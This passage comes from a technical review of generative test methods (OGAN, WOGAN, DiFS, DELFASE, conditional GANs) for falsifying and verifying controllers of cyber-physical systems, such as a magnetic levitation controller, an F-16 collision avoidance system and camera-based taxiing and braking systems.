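The later OGAN paper leaves out this benchmark and the other joint requirements because it deals only with single requirements. Winsten and Porres (2025) returned to the problem in *Unified Search for Multi-Requirement Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* with MRUS, which uses OGAN to generate tests and evaluates all the requirements together. They argue that testing requirements one after another repeats work. They report a high falsification rate with few executions on all the ARCH-COMP 2024 competition benchmarks. These include the levitation controller, but most of the systems have conventional controllers.

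Other researchers have worked on the problem without GANs. Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and Åkesson, in *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification*, concentrate on one requirement at a time but compute the robustness of all of them after every simulation. *Parametric Falsification of Many Probabilistic Requirements under Flakiness* (2025) treats the requirements as separate objectives and allows for simulations that give different results when repeated, whereas OGAN assumes a deterministic system.

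All three algorithms from 2022 stop at the first violation of any requirement, but a developer who wants to know how a system fails under different conditions needs an example for each condition. In *Testing cyber-physical systems with explicit output coverage*, Peltomäki, Winsten and colleagues (2024) have the tester describe each behaviour of interest as a separate STL requirement on the system's outputs. For a self-driving car, one requirement might describe leaving the lane during a sharp left turn, and another leaving it during a sharp right turn. The goal is to find at least one test that produces each behaviour.

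The Explicit Output Coverage algorithm trains several WOGANs in parallel, one for each requirement, on a shared collection of tests, so a test generated for one requirement also provides training data for the others, as in Algorithm 2. The system under test was the lane-keeping system of an autonomous car, treated as a black box. Compared with two kinds of random search, the algorithm covered more of the requirements, produced matching tests more often and needed fewer runs of the system. It also beat a version that trained the models one after another without sharing data, which suggests that tests made for one behaviour help in the search for others.

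## Training a generator to produce many different violations

OGAN stops at the first violation, whereas WOGAN keeps searching until the budget runs out. Peltomäki and Porres define WOGAN's goal as a generator that samples uniformly from all tests that violate a given requirement, though WOGAN only approximates this.

### Why several violations can be more useful than one

Suppose the test (1.2, 2.8, 1.5) makes the levitation controller fail. The developer cannot tell from this test alone whether the cause is the jump up, the height of 2.8 or the drop back to 1.5. If (2.7, 2.9, 1.5) and (2.0, 2.8, 1.4) fail too, the large drop at the end becomes the most likely cause, because it is the only feature all three tests share apart from the high middle reference. Near-copies of the first test would have done little to narrow down the cause.

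Peltomäki and colleagues hypothesize in the first WOGAN paper that varied failures help to find root causes. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) offers some indirect support. It describes a method that uses many labelled tests of physical systems and networks to learn readable rules about which inputs cause failures. The best version's rules had an average accuracy of 83%. However, these failures came from invalid or unrealistic inputs, not from faults in a controller.

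A developer can also learn a good deal from one failure. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (2026) mentions delta debugging, which repeatedly simplifies a failing input as long as it still fails. For the magnet, this might show that the first jump is irrelevant. But to find a second, unrelated fault, the tester needs a different violation. The WOGAN experiments measured how varied the tests were, but not whether the variety helped anyone find a fault.

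Many other test generators get variety by rewarding tests that differ from earlier ones, so their designers must first decide how to measure the difference between two roads or two throttle signals. WOGAN instead relies on a Wasserstein GAN's ability to reproduce the variety in its training data.

### The Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein GAN trains its generator to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the generated samples and the training samples. If each distribution is a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. In symbols,

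W(P, Q) = min over γ of the average of ‖x − y‖,

where γ is a transport plan, a rule for pairing samples x from P with samples y from Q so that each distribution is used up exactly.

Suppose each test is a single number, half of the training tests are −0.5 and half are 0.5, and all of them are violations. A generator that always outputs −0.5 has a distance of 0.5 from the training tests, because half of its output would have to move by 1. A generator that outputs the two values equally often has a distance of 0. OGAN's objective would not distinguish these generators, because both produce only violations.

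The Wasserstein distance also falls as a generator's output moves closer to the training data, even before the two overlap. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) explain in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that an ordinary GAN with an optimal discriminator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, which often leaves the generator with vanishing gradients. If all training samples are at 0, moving all generated samples from 1 to 0.1 reduces the Wasserstein distance from 1 to 0.1 but leaves the divergence at ln 2.

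### The critic and the gradient penalty

Searching through all possible transport plans is impractical, but a mathematical result called the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the same distance in another form:

W(P, Q) = max over f of (average of f over P − average of f over Q).

Here f must be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. In the one-number example, f(x) = x averages 0 over the training tests and −0.5 over tests from the generator that always outputs −0.5. The difference is 0.5, as before. Without the Lipschitz condition, f(x) = 100x would give a difference of 50, and there would be no maximum.

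The critic is a neural network that approximates the best f. Training raises the critic's output on training samples and lowers it on generated ones. Training the generator then changes the generated samples to raise the critic's output on them. The critic's output is not a probability, unlike an ordinary discriminator's.

The original Wasserstein GAN enforced the Lipschitz condition by clipping every weight of the critic to a small range. Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipping pushed critics towards overly simple functions. In their experiments with deep networks, it also made the gradients explode or vanish, depending on the range. They replaced it with a penalty on the critic's slope. For a training sample x and a generated sample x̃, the critic's loss is

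f(x̃) − f(x) + λ·(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)², with x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃.

The number ε is random between 0 and 1, so the point x̂ lies at a random position on the line between the two samples. The penalty weight λ is 10. The penalty applies to slopes both below and above 1, because the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the lines that connect optimally paired samples.

WOGAN uses this method, but the loss in the 2024 WOGAN preprint appears to have x̂ instead of x̃ in its first term. This is probably a misprint, since the duality compares training samples with generated ones, not with mixtures of the two. A program that followed the misprint would probably still work. If the critic is roughly linear between the two samples, f(x̂) − f(x) is on average half of f(x̃) − f(x), so the misprint would halve the weight of this difference relative to the penalty.

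The penalty is a practical approximation. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) points out that a critic trained this way does not necessarily estimate the Wasserstein distance, partly because the method pairs samples at random rather than optimally. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends penalising only slopes above 1 and reports that this makes training more stable and less sensitive to λ.

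The main evidence for the method comes from images. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small photographs. By one threshold of image quality, 189 succeeded with the gradient penalty and 42 with the ordinary GAN objective. WOGAN has at most 1,500 tests to learn from, so this stability may not carry over fully. As described, WOGAN also gives the critic the same structure as the generator, including batch normalisation, which rescales values using the whole batch. Gulrajani and colleagues advise against batch normalisation in the critic because it makes the output for one sample depend on the others, while the penalty treats each sample separately.

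### Generator, critic and analyzer

WOGAN has a third network, the analyzer, which does the same regression as OGAN's discriminator.

| Network | Input | Output | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | 10 random numbers | a test | the critic's slope |
| Critic | a test | a score that is higher for tests like those in the training batch | selected low-robustness tests and generated tests |
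| Analyzer | a test | predicted scaled robustness | all tests run so far |

The critic never receives a robustness value, so it can only compare generated tests with the tests WOGAN selects for training. The analyzer predicts robustness, but WOGAN does not use the analyzer's gradient to train the generator, whereas OGAN uses its discriminator's gradient. The analyzer affects the generator only by determining which tests are run, and therefore which are available for later training.

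With the settings for a budget of 1,500 tests, WOGAN works as follows:

1. Run 75 random tests and store them with their scaled robustness.
2. With a probability of 21%, run another random test, store it and repeat this step. Otherwise, go on to step 3.
3. If at least three tests have been added since the last training, train the analyzer on all stored tests. Then train the generator and the critic on selected ones.
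4. Generate candidates and choose one with the analyzer, using OGAN's rising threshold.
5. Run the chosen test, store the result and return to step 2.

Unlike OGAN, WOGAN creates its networks once and keeps training them. In each short training session, the analyzer makes 10 passes over the stored tests, and the generator and critic train on two batches of up to 32 tests, with five critic updates for every generator update. On the levitation controller, a session took about 0.03 seconds and a simulation about one second, so simulations accounted for 97% of the running time.

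### Selecting the training data

If the generator trained on all stored tests equally, it would learn to imitate a collection that consists mostly of safe tests. WOGAN therefore trains it on the tests with the lowest robustness and becomes stricter as the search goes on. The eligible share of the stored tests is

Q = 0.4·R + 0.1,

where R is the fraction of the budget left after the initial random phase. R falls from 1 to 0, so the eligible share shrinks from 50% to 10%. This follows the description that Peltomäki and Porres give in words. Their pseudocode divides the remaining budget by the number of initial random tests instead, which would make R equal to 19 at the start of a 1,500-test search and the eligible share 770%.

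The number of eligible tests rises from about 37 after the random phase to about 242 near test 930, because the collection grows faster than the eligible share shrinks. The number then falls to 150 at the end.

WOGAN sorts the eligible tests by robustness into ten bins of equal width, from 0 to the highest robustness among them. The lowest bin has weight 10, the next 9, and so on down to 1, but empty bins have weight 0. To fill a batch, WOGAN repeatedly draws a bin with probability proportional to its weight and takes a random test from that bin, without putting it back.

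For example, suppose that a levitation search has run 930 of its 1,500 tests. The 570 that remain are 40% of the 1,425 tests after the random phase, so R = 0.4 and Q = 0.26, which makes 242 tests eligible. Suppose further that their highest robustness is 0.20 and that none is below 0.06. Each bin is then 0.02 wide and the first three are empty. The remaining weights add up to 28. With invented numbers of tests in each bin, the chances for the first draw are:

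| Bin | Scaled robustness | Weight | Chance of the bin | Tests in it | Chance of each test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.06–0.08 | 7 | 25% | 5 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.08–0.10 | 6 | 21% | 12 | 1.8% |
| 6 | 0.10–0.12 | 5 | 18% | 25 | 0.7% |
| 7 | 0.12–0.14 | 4 | 14% | 35 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 0.14–0.16 | 3 | 11% | 45 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 0.16–0.18 | 2 | 7% | 55 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.18–0.20 | 1 | 4% | 65 | 0.05% |

WOGAN is about 90 times as likely to draw a test from bin 4 as one from bin 10. In 32 draws, it would pick bin 4 eight times on average, but that bin holds only five tests. Once bin 4 is empty, WOGAN takes a test from the next bin that still has one.

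Before these draws, WOGAN considers the newest tests separately, because older tests could otherwise crowd them out. For each new test, it draws a bin by weight and includes the test if the test's own bin is the same or lower. In the example, a new test with robustness 0.07 is always included. One with robustness 0.15 belongs to bin 8 and is included only if the draw gives bin 8, 9 or 10, which happens 21% of the time. A new test with robustness above 0.20 is not eligible.

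The 2022 version of WOGAN divided the whole range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and had no rule for new tests. That worked for the lane-keeping car, whose scores covered the full range. On the hardest requirement for the chasing cars, where 10,000 random tests all scored 0.008 or less, every test would have fallen into one bin, making the selection random. The current version avoids this by adapting the bins to the eligible tests. It still needs robustness to take many different values, so Peltomäki and Porres left out the pacemaker benchmark, where robustness is based on a count.

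The selection depends on a test's robustness but not on how much the test resembles others. If four of the five tests in bin 4 are near-copies of one another, the generator learns to produce more like them, and these may then enter the collection too. The procedure has no step that moves the balance back towards the uniform distribution WOGAN is meant to produce. The random tests, which make up about a quarter of the budget, can counter this build-up only if some of them land in other low-robustness regions.

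### Measuring variety and closeness to violation

Nobody knows the full set of violating tests for these benchmarks, so Peltomäki and Porres could not compare WOGAN's generators with the ideal one. They instead measured two properties of a sample of generated tests.

The diversity score measures how much the tests differ. Two tests are similar if 1 − 2·max|xᵢ − yᵢ| is at least 0.9, which means no entry differs by more than 0.05. For the magnet, (1.20, 2.80, 1.50) and (1.23, 2.76, 1.50) are similar. A program goes through the tests in a fixed order and puts each one into the first group whose members are all similar to it, or starts a new group if there is none. The diversity score is the number of groups divided by the number of tests.

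The quantile scores measure how close the tests come to a violation. A quarter of the tests have robustness at or below the lower score, and three quarters have robustness at or below the upper score. An ideal generator would score 0 on both.

Peltomäki and Porres trained 50 generators per benchmark, each with a budget of 1,500 tests. They then drew 1,500 new tests from each generator, using its analyzer to select them, and compared the results with 1,500 random tests:

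| Benchmark | Controller | Diversity, random | Diversity, WOGAN | Quantiles, random | Quantiles, WOGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levitation, β = 0.03 | neural network | 0.996 | 0.663 | 0.163 and 0.461 | 0.084 and 0.161 |
| Levitation, β = 0.04 | neural network | 0.996 | 0.576 | 0.219 and 0.488 | 0.147 and 0.204 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | conventional | 0.922 | 0.520 | 0.060 and 0.113 | 0.046 and 0.066 |
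| Automatic transmission, speed below 35 for 4 seconds at low engine speed | conventional | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.539 and 0.892 | 0.002 and 0.086 |

On both levitation requirements, about three quarters of WOGAN's tests came as close to a violation as the best quarter of the random tests. The comparison excludes the 1,500 simulations used to train each generator, so it shows the quality of the trained generator, not the efficiency of the search.

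WOGAN's levitation tests were also less varied than random search's, with 67% of its diversity for β = 0.03 and 58% for β = 0.04. Peltomäki and Porres class this as a moderate loss. They argue that some loss is unavoidable because low-robustness tests occupy only part of the input space, and that it is more apparent in a three-dimensional space. Each test has three entries, so the tests similar to a given one fill about 0.05³, or 0.0125%, of the space. After 1,500 mutually dissimilar tests, another random test would have about a 19% chance of being similar to one of them.

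Random search's diversity score of 0.996 on the levitation benchmark does not fit this argument. The score depends only on the test vectors, which have three entries in both the levitation and F-16 benchmarks, so random tests should score the same on both. A calculation for 1,500 uniform tests gives about 0.92 with three entries, which matches the F-16's 0.922, and 0.996 with four. Either the levitation tests had an extra entry in this experiment or the scoring differed, so the size of the diversity loss on the levitation controller is uncertain.

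In larger input spaces, the diversity score is almost useless for detecting a partial collapse. Each transmission test has twelve entries. If a generator confined every entry to a tenth of its range, its tests would come from a trillionth of the input space, yet 1,500 of them would still score about 0.96. WOGAN's score of 1.000 therefore shows that its generator does not just repeat a few tests, but the generator could still have missed most kinds of violation.

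A high diversity score is not always good, either. None of the 75,000 random tests violated the looser levitation requirement, so violations probably fill less than 0.004% of the input space. An ideal generator would draw all its tests from that region, so its diversity would probably be far below 0.576. WOGAN's tests for this requirement were varied mostly because they passed, and only one of the 50 generators produced any violation.

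Counting groups among only the violating tests better matches WOGAN's goal. On the stricter levitation requirement, its samples contained 25.8 groups of violations on average, against 11.0 for random search. In the 2022 lane-keeping study of a conventional driving program, Peltomäki and colleagues measured variety by the median distance between the shapes of failing roads. WOGAN found more failing roads than random search, but they were less varied, with a median distance of 11.5 against 16.4. Frenetic, a genetic algorithm with hand-written rules for altering roads, had a median distance of 16.9, though its roads had more points and so could vary more.

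### Replacing parts of WOGAN

To find out which parts of WOGAN matter, Peltomäki and Porres first drew tests from the trained generators without using the analyzer to select them. They then trained new generators, each with one part of the algorithm changed, and drew tests from them in the same way. One variant chose its training data at random from all stored tests. Another replaced the analyzer's predictions with random numbers. The last had a perfect analyzer, which ran the real simulation for every candidate without counting these runs against the budget.

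The results for the levitation controller were:

| Version | Diversity, β = 0.03 | Upper quantile, β = 0.03 | Diversity, β = 0.04 | Upper quantile, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WOGAN with selection by the analyzer | 0.663 | 0.161 | 0.576 | 0.204 |
| WOGAN without selection | 0.841 | 0.231 | 0.820 | 0.298 |
| Random training data | 0.936 | 0.247 | 0.936 | 0.298 |
| Random analyzer | 0.927 | 0.227 | 0.914 | 0.280 |
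| Perfect analyzer | 0.868 | 0.228 | 0.826 | 0.300 |

Selection by the analyzer clearly lowered the robustness of the tests, but it also reduced their diversity to some extent. It made a much larger difference on the transmission requirement in the earlier table, where the upper quantile was 0.655 without selection and 0.086 with it. The unselected transmission tests included a cluster with robustness near 0.9. Peltomäki and Porres suspect that this cluster comes from the safer tests kept in the training data for variety.

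Another explanation is that the requirement applies only if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm. A run that peaks at about 4,600 rpm therefore passes, with a scaled robustness of 0.89, which is also the upper quantile for random tests on all three transmission requirements of this form. A generated test that opens the throttle slightly too far may therefore jump from a near-violation to about 0.9. The analyzer can filter out such tests even if the generator never learns to avoid them.

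The three altered versions ranked no lower than ordinary WOGAN on the levitation controller, so there is no clear evidence that the data selection or the analyzer's predictions improved the generator there. The ranking treats two generators as tied on a quantile if the ranges within one standard deviation of their averages overlap. Data selection and the analyzer mattered more on conventional systems, where random training data gave worse generators on all the transmission, fuel-control and chasing-car requirements, and a random analyzer did so on three transmission requirements.

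Peltomäki and Porres conclude that each part compensates for weaknesses in the other. If the training data is random, the analyzer still favours promising tests for execution. If the analyzer is random, the data selection still keeps most bad tests out of training. They did not test a version with both parts random, which they expect would do about as well as random search. Without that control, we cannot rule out that some of the improvement comes from the generator itself, for example from the tendency of OGAN's new generators to produce nearly constant signals.

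### Why a perfect analyzer did not help

The perfect analyzer made no predictive errors during training, but the generators trained with it ranked the same as ordinary WOGAN's. Peltomäki and Porres take this as a sign that their analyzer is already good enough. That may be true for training, but there are also other reasons why better predictions would have had little effect.

One reason is the rising threshold. With a perfect analyzer, a quarter of the generator's tests for β = 0.03 had a robustness of 0.120 or less, and three quarters had 0.228 or less. The threshold reaches 0.14 at the third candidate, so a test would usually have been accepted after about three candidates. A perfect analyzer can pick the best of three tests more reliably than an ordinary one, but the best is often not much better than the second best. A stricter threshold might have made the analyzer's accuracy more valuable.

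The data selection reduces the effect further. When the ordinary analyzer wrongly recommends a safe test, the simulation reveals the test's true robustness, so the test probably never enters the generator's training data. The mistake wastes one simulation but does not train the generator on false information.

The generator may also limit the results more than the analyzer does. It learns to imitate a batch of tests, and even a perfect analyzer gives it no information about how to change a test to lower its robustness. More accurate predictions also cannot correct a generator that reproduces its training data poorly. On the transmission requirement, even the generators trained with a perfect analyzer had an upper quantile of 0.668, although their training favoured the tests with the lowest robustness in the collection.

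Despite this result, prediction errors may still cause harm in OGAN, because its generator directly follows the slope of the predictions. The comparison also left out using the analyzer to select tests from a finished WOGAN generator. An inaccurate analyzer can reject real violations at that stage, as happened on the fuel-control benchmark.

### Comparing generated failures with known ones

A stricter test of variety is to collect real failures independently and check how many of them a generator can reproduce. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, applied this test to DiFS, which uses a diffusion model instead of a GAN. They note that OGAN targets single kinds of failure. They want likely failures to appear more often than unlikely ones, a slightly different goal from WOGAN's, which is for all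 failures to appear equally often.

DiFS trains similarly to WOGAN. It generates disturbances such as sensor noise, simulates them, and trains the next version of the model on those with robustness below a threshold. The threshold is a low quantile of the latest results, so it moves towards failure as the model improves. The model also takes a desired robustness as an input, so the tester can ask for failures directly. On a simple two-dimensional problem, this input halved the number of training rounds.

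For each system, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 failures by random sampling and measured coverage, the share of these failures with a generated test close by. On a simulated moon lander with a conventional controller, DiFS had a coverage of 0.88, and 67% of its tests were failures. Adaptive stress testing, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to cause failures, had a higher failure rate of 91% but a coverage of only 0.03. Its agent had learned to cause one kind of failure repeatedly, which could not be seen from the failure rate alone.

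On an F-16 ground collision system, which also has a conventional controller, DiFS reached a coverage of 0.98. Each training run took 100,000 simulations on both systems, far more than WOGAN is allowed. Measuring coverage can take even more simulations. The moon lander failed so rarely that collecting the 1,000 reference cases took two billion random simulations, or about 520 days on a single processor core.

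GANs can still be useful alongside diffusion models, which generate samples slowly. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) trains a diffusion model to produce failures in simulated traffic, then trains a faster model to imitate it using a GAN-style discriminator. The faster model's coverage was close to the diffusion model's in three of four traffic scenarios.

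## Generators paired with a controller in training, a fault predictor or an image model

OGAN and WOGAN use their networks only to search for tests of a finished controller. Other methods pair a generator with a second network for different purposes. One trains the controller against the generator. Another, the fault injection method DELFASE, generates malfunctions instead of inputs. A third trains a GAN to replace the camera of a controller that works from images.

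### Training an attacker and a controller together

Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, train two neural networks in the same simulation. The defender is the controller, and the attacker sets conditions in the surroundings, such as the friction under a cart. At every time step, the attacker receives the part of the state it can observe and a few random numbers, and outputs the conditions for that step. The defender receives its own observations and outputs a command, and the simulation computes the next state from both outputs. The attacker can therefore react to the controller during a run, whereas OGAN fixes the whole test in advance.

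A single number J, based on STL robustness, measures how safe a run was:

J(θ_A, θ_D) = Σ R(s_t, …, s_{t+h−1}), summed over t from 0 to H − h.

Here H is the number of steps in the run, and R is the robustness of h consecutive states. Training adjusts the attacker's weights θ_A to lower J and the defender's weights θ_D to raise it, so the joint objective is

min over θ_A, max over θ_D of J(θ_A, θ_D).

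The two networks have exactly opposite goals, as in an ordinary GAN, but there are no real samples to imitate. In training, a run had 40 steps of 0.05 seconds and R covered ten steps at a time, so J added up 31 overlapping windows. Each training round works as follows:

1. Draw a random starting state.
2. Simulate a run with both networks, compute J and update the attacker once to lower it.
3. Simulate from the same starting state and update the defender to raise J. Do this twice.

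The updates require a model of the system that software can differentiate. To calculate how an attacker weight affects J, the training procedure works backwards through all 40 steps, using the rate at which each next state changes with the current state and both networks' outputs. Bortolussi and colleagues do not list this as a condition, but it follows from their pseudocode, and both of their case studies use explicit equations of motion. A simulator that only returns recordings would not be enough. OGAN avoids this requirement by following the slope of its discriminator. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a related method from 2017, avoids it by training a controller and its opponent from rewards.

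Adding up the windows suits the defender better than the attacker. Bortolussi and colleagues chose the sum so that a controller that fails briefly still gets credit for the rest of the run, but this means J can be high even if the run contains a violation. Suppose every window has a robustness of 0.2. An attacker that lowers one window to −0.5 causes a violation and reduces J by 0.7. An attacker that lowers all 31 windows to 0.1 reduces J by 3.1 without causing any violation, so training favours the second attacker.

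A similar problem arises with several requirements. Bortolussi and colleagues normalise the requirements' robustness values and add them with fixed weights. The weighted sum prevents one requirement from hiding the others, as can happen when taking the minimum, but a large margin on one requirement can offset a violation of another.

In the first case study, a cart balanced a pole while following a moving target. The attacker set the friction and moved the target. The defender, a network with two layers of ten neurons, had to keep the distance to the target and the pole's angle within limits. Bortolussi and colleagues tested the trained pair from 1,000 random starting states, for ten seconds each, and the defender met both requirements every time. A conventional controller did worse overall and broke the limits in a few cases, although the low rate of 20 commands per second may have disadvantaged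 it.

In the second case study, the attacker drove the leading car and the defender drove the car behind. The cars started 2 to 6 metres apart, at 15 to 20 metres per second. Over 1,000 random starts, the defender generally kept a much larger safety margin than a conventional controller. Another version of the task added a requirement on energy use, with a weight of 0.02 against 0.98 for distance. There, the defender kept its distance but drove inefficiently.

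The tested controllers are therefore neural, but the results are better evidence for the defender than for the attacker as a test generator. On the cart, the attacker caused no violations in 1,000 runs. Either the defender was safe under all the conditions the attacker could create, or the attacker was too weak to find the exceptions. The attacker had only one layer of ten neurons and was updated once for every two defender updates. Bortolussi and colleagues tuned this ratio by hand because an attacker that is too strong prevents the defender from learning. Training a new attacker against the finished defender would be a harder test, and a tester could use the same approach on an existing neural controller.

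A little evidence suggests that the attacker makes driving harder. In one example run, the leading car ignored the car behind it, and both the defender and the conventional controller stayed safe. But Bortolussi and colleagues do not compare how often the attacker and random disturbances cause violations, so the benefit of training the attacker is unclear.

### DELFASE: generating faults

*DELFASE* (Sedaghatbaf, Moradi and colleagues, 2022) uses a GAN for fault injection, in which engineers deliberately disturb a system and check whether it stays safe. It tests a Simulink model of adaptive cruise control, in which one car follows another. DELFASE adds an offset to the acceleration command on its way from the controller to the car. Each fault is defined by the offset's size, start time and duration, all between 0 and 7. A fault is critical if it brings the cars within 4 metres of each other.

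The paper does not describe a neural network in the cruise controller, so its results are at most indirect evidence about neural controllers. The disturbance also enters after the controller has computed its command, so the controller's decisions may have been correct even when a critical fault shows that the system cannot tolerate a particular malfunction.

DELFASE's generator turns 100 random numbers into the three fault parameters, and its discriminator predicts whether a fault is critical. The method needs no equations or source code, only a way to inject faults and observe the distance. Each round has four steps:

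1. The generator proposes 128 faults.
2. DELFASE injects each fault in a separate simulation and labels it as critical or non-critical.
3. It selects 32 of the labelled faults and trains the discriminator on them.
4. It freezes the discriminator and trains the generator to produce faults that the discriminator classifies as critical.

This resembles OGAN's loop, but DELFASE simulates every fault that the generator proposes, and its discriminator learns from yes-or-no labels. Unlike robustness values, these labels do not distinguish near misses from safe runs.

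The passive and active modes differ only in step 3. In passive mode, DELFASE selects the 32 faults at random. In active mode, it ranks faults by a weighted sum of the discriminator's uncertainty about the label and the fault's dissimilarity to those already in the labelled data. Dissimilarity has more weight in early rounds, and uncertainty has more later.

For example, suppose that fault A scores 0.05 for uncertainty and 0.6 for dissimilarity, while fault B scores 0.45 and 0.1. With a weight of 0.8 on dissimilarity and 0.2 on uncertainty, A gets 0.49 and B gets 0.17, so A ranks higher. With the weights reversed, A gets 0.16 and B gets 0.38. (All these numbers are invented.)

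Active learning usually saves effort by choosing which examples to label. DELFASE chooses examples only after running all 128 simulations, so this does not reduce the number of simulations in a round. It also saves little training time, since training takes only 1.0 seconds in passive mode and 1.4 in active mode, compared with up to 307 seconds for a round of simulations. Training on all 128 results, as OGAN does with its stored tests, would probably have added very little to the running time.

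Sedaghatbaf and colleagues measure success by fault coverage, the number of critical faults found so far divided by the number of faults injected:

| Faults injected | Passive mode | Active mode | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 0% | 30% | 11% |
| 2,560 | 23% | 56% | 10% |
| 6,400 | 62% | 79% | 10% |
| 12,800 | 81% | 89% | 10% |

Both modes eventually did far better than random sampling, but passive mode started worse, with no critical faults among its first 1,280. Active mode learned faster, and the gap between 81% and 89% comes almost entirely from the first half of the search. In the last 40 rounds, all 5,120 faults in each mode were critical. The figures don't include the spread across repeated searches, so it is uncertain how reliably active mode gets this head start.

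A generator that repeated one critical fault forever would approach 100% fault coverage because, despite its name, the metric does not measure what share of the critical faults a search has found. Sedaghatbaf and colleagues do not report how varied the faults were, so the perfect score in the last 40 rounds could mean that the generator had collapsed onto a small region.

The benchmark may also have been easy. Before the experiment, Sedaghatbaf and colleagues injected 100 faults with at least two parameters above 7, and 87 were critical. If large values are generally more dangerous, the generator only had to learn to make the parameters large. A rule that always picks values close to 7 would have been a useful comparison.

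The experiment used a single scenario with two cars. A generator can also take the scenario as an input. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) train a diffusion model that, given any initial traffic state, generates failures of an autonomous car at a four-way intersection.

### A GAN in place of the camera

Some neural controllers receive camera images instead of measurements such as position and speed. A tester can easily give a range for a position, but not for the images a camera might record. Even a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels has 128 values, and most combinations of those values look like noise. Testers can add small disturbances to real images, but these do not cover changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway.

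Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, use a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a description of the desired image as well as random numbers. They study an aircraft taxiing along a runway with a camera on its wing. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two latent numbers, and outputs an 8-by-16-pixel image. The latent numbers account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible.

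The discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. It also receives the position and heading, so a realistic image of the wrong part of the runway counts as a fake. The training data consisted of 10,000 flight simulator images, each labeled with its position and heading. Training does not involve the controller, in which a neural network estimates the position and heading from the image and a simple formula computes the steering angle from those estimates.

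Connecting the generator to the controller produces a single network with four inputs instead of 128. Katz and colleagues used this network to verify the controller. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed bounds on the steering angle for each cell that hold for every permitted value of the latent numbers. From these bounds and the aircraft's equations of motion, they proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on it and settles near the centre within 16 seconds. They mention that the combined network could also be used to search for failures.

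### Searching for violations in generated images

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, apply the approach to a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. Their conditional GAN draws a 32-by-32-pixel image from the distance to the vehicle and four latent numbers. One test proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting distance and speed.
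2. Choose the latent numbers and have the generator draw the image for the current distance.
3. Give the image to the neural controller, which outputs a braking force.
4. Compute the new distance and speed, and return to step 2 until the car stops or hits the vehicle.

The search needs the equations of motion but not the controller's weights. The GAN here only generates the images and does not choose the tests. Cai and colleagues divided the distances from 0 to 60 metres and the speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells and ran 5,000 simulations from each, choosing the starting points at random. For a convolutional controller, the simulations found a collision in 3,463 cells. Formal verification proved another 2,669 cells safe, which left 3,868 undecided.

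In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) settled all the undecided cells for the same GAN. They found collisions in 3,464 cells and proved the other 6,536 safe, using 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. They also report that sampling starting states and latent numbers uniformly finds most failing runs.

This is an unusually complete check on random search, which had missed only one unsafe cell. A trained test generator such as OGAN would have added little. But the search used about 50 million simulations, which is practical only because the generated images are small and quick to compute. The problem was also easy because many of the collisions were unavoidable. With the constants that Akinwande and colleagues give, the car can brake at no more than 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s.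 From roughly a third of the starting states, it would hit the vehicle even if it braked fully from the start. Most of the unsafe cells are therefore not evidence of a fault in the controller.

### Conclusions hold only for images the generator can draw

These studies run the controller with a generator in place of the camera. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. The tester may miss real violations if the generator cannot produce some real images, and it may find violations that could never happen if the generator produces images that no camera would record.

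Katz and colleagues encountered both problems. They needed a simpler generator for the verification software, but their first attempt had mode collapse and produced only images of the runway between the dashes of the centre line. A proof based on that generator would not have covered images that show a dash. They replaced it with a network trained to imitate their original generator. This network often produced images with visible defects when a latent number was close to −1 or 1, so they restricted the latent numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8.

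Restricting the latent space can make images more realistic but less varied. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured this trade-off on image classifiers rather than controllers. They moved each latent vector towards the average one, and for handwritten digits, keeping 60% of the original distance produced the most valid tests. The share of tests that human reviewers judged valid rose from 44% to 80%, while a measure of diversity fell from 0.194 to 0.152. Road-test generators also produce some invalid roads.

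Katz and colleagues check for missing images by computing a form of recall. For each training image, they measure the distance to the closest image that the generator can draw for the same position and heading. Recall is the share of training images for which this distance is below a chosen limit. It correctly ranked the collapsed generator below the other one. But it detects only gaps relative to the training images, which came from one 200-metre stretch of one runway. Katz and colleagues leave other weather conditions and times of day to future work, and a high recall would not show how the controller behaves in them.

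*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) turns the requirement into a formal assumption. Let h(s, ω) be the real image in state s under conditions ω, and g(s, z) the generated image with latent vector z. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes that

for every s and ω, some z gives ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

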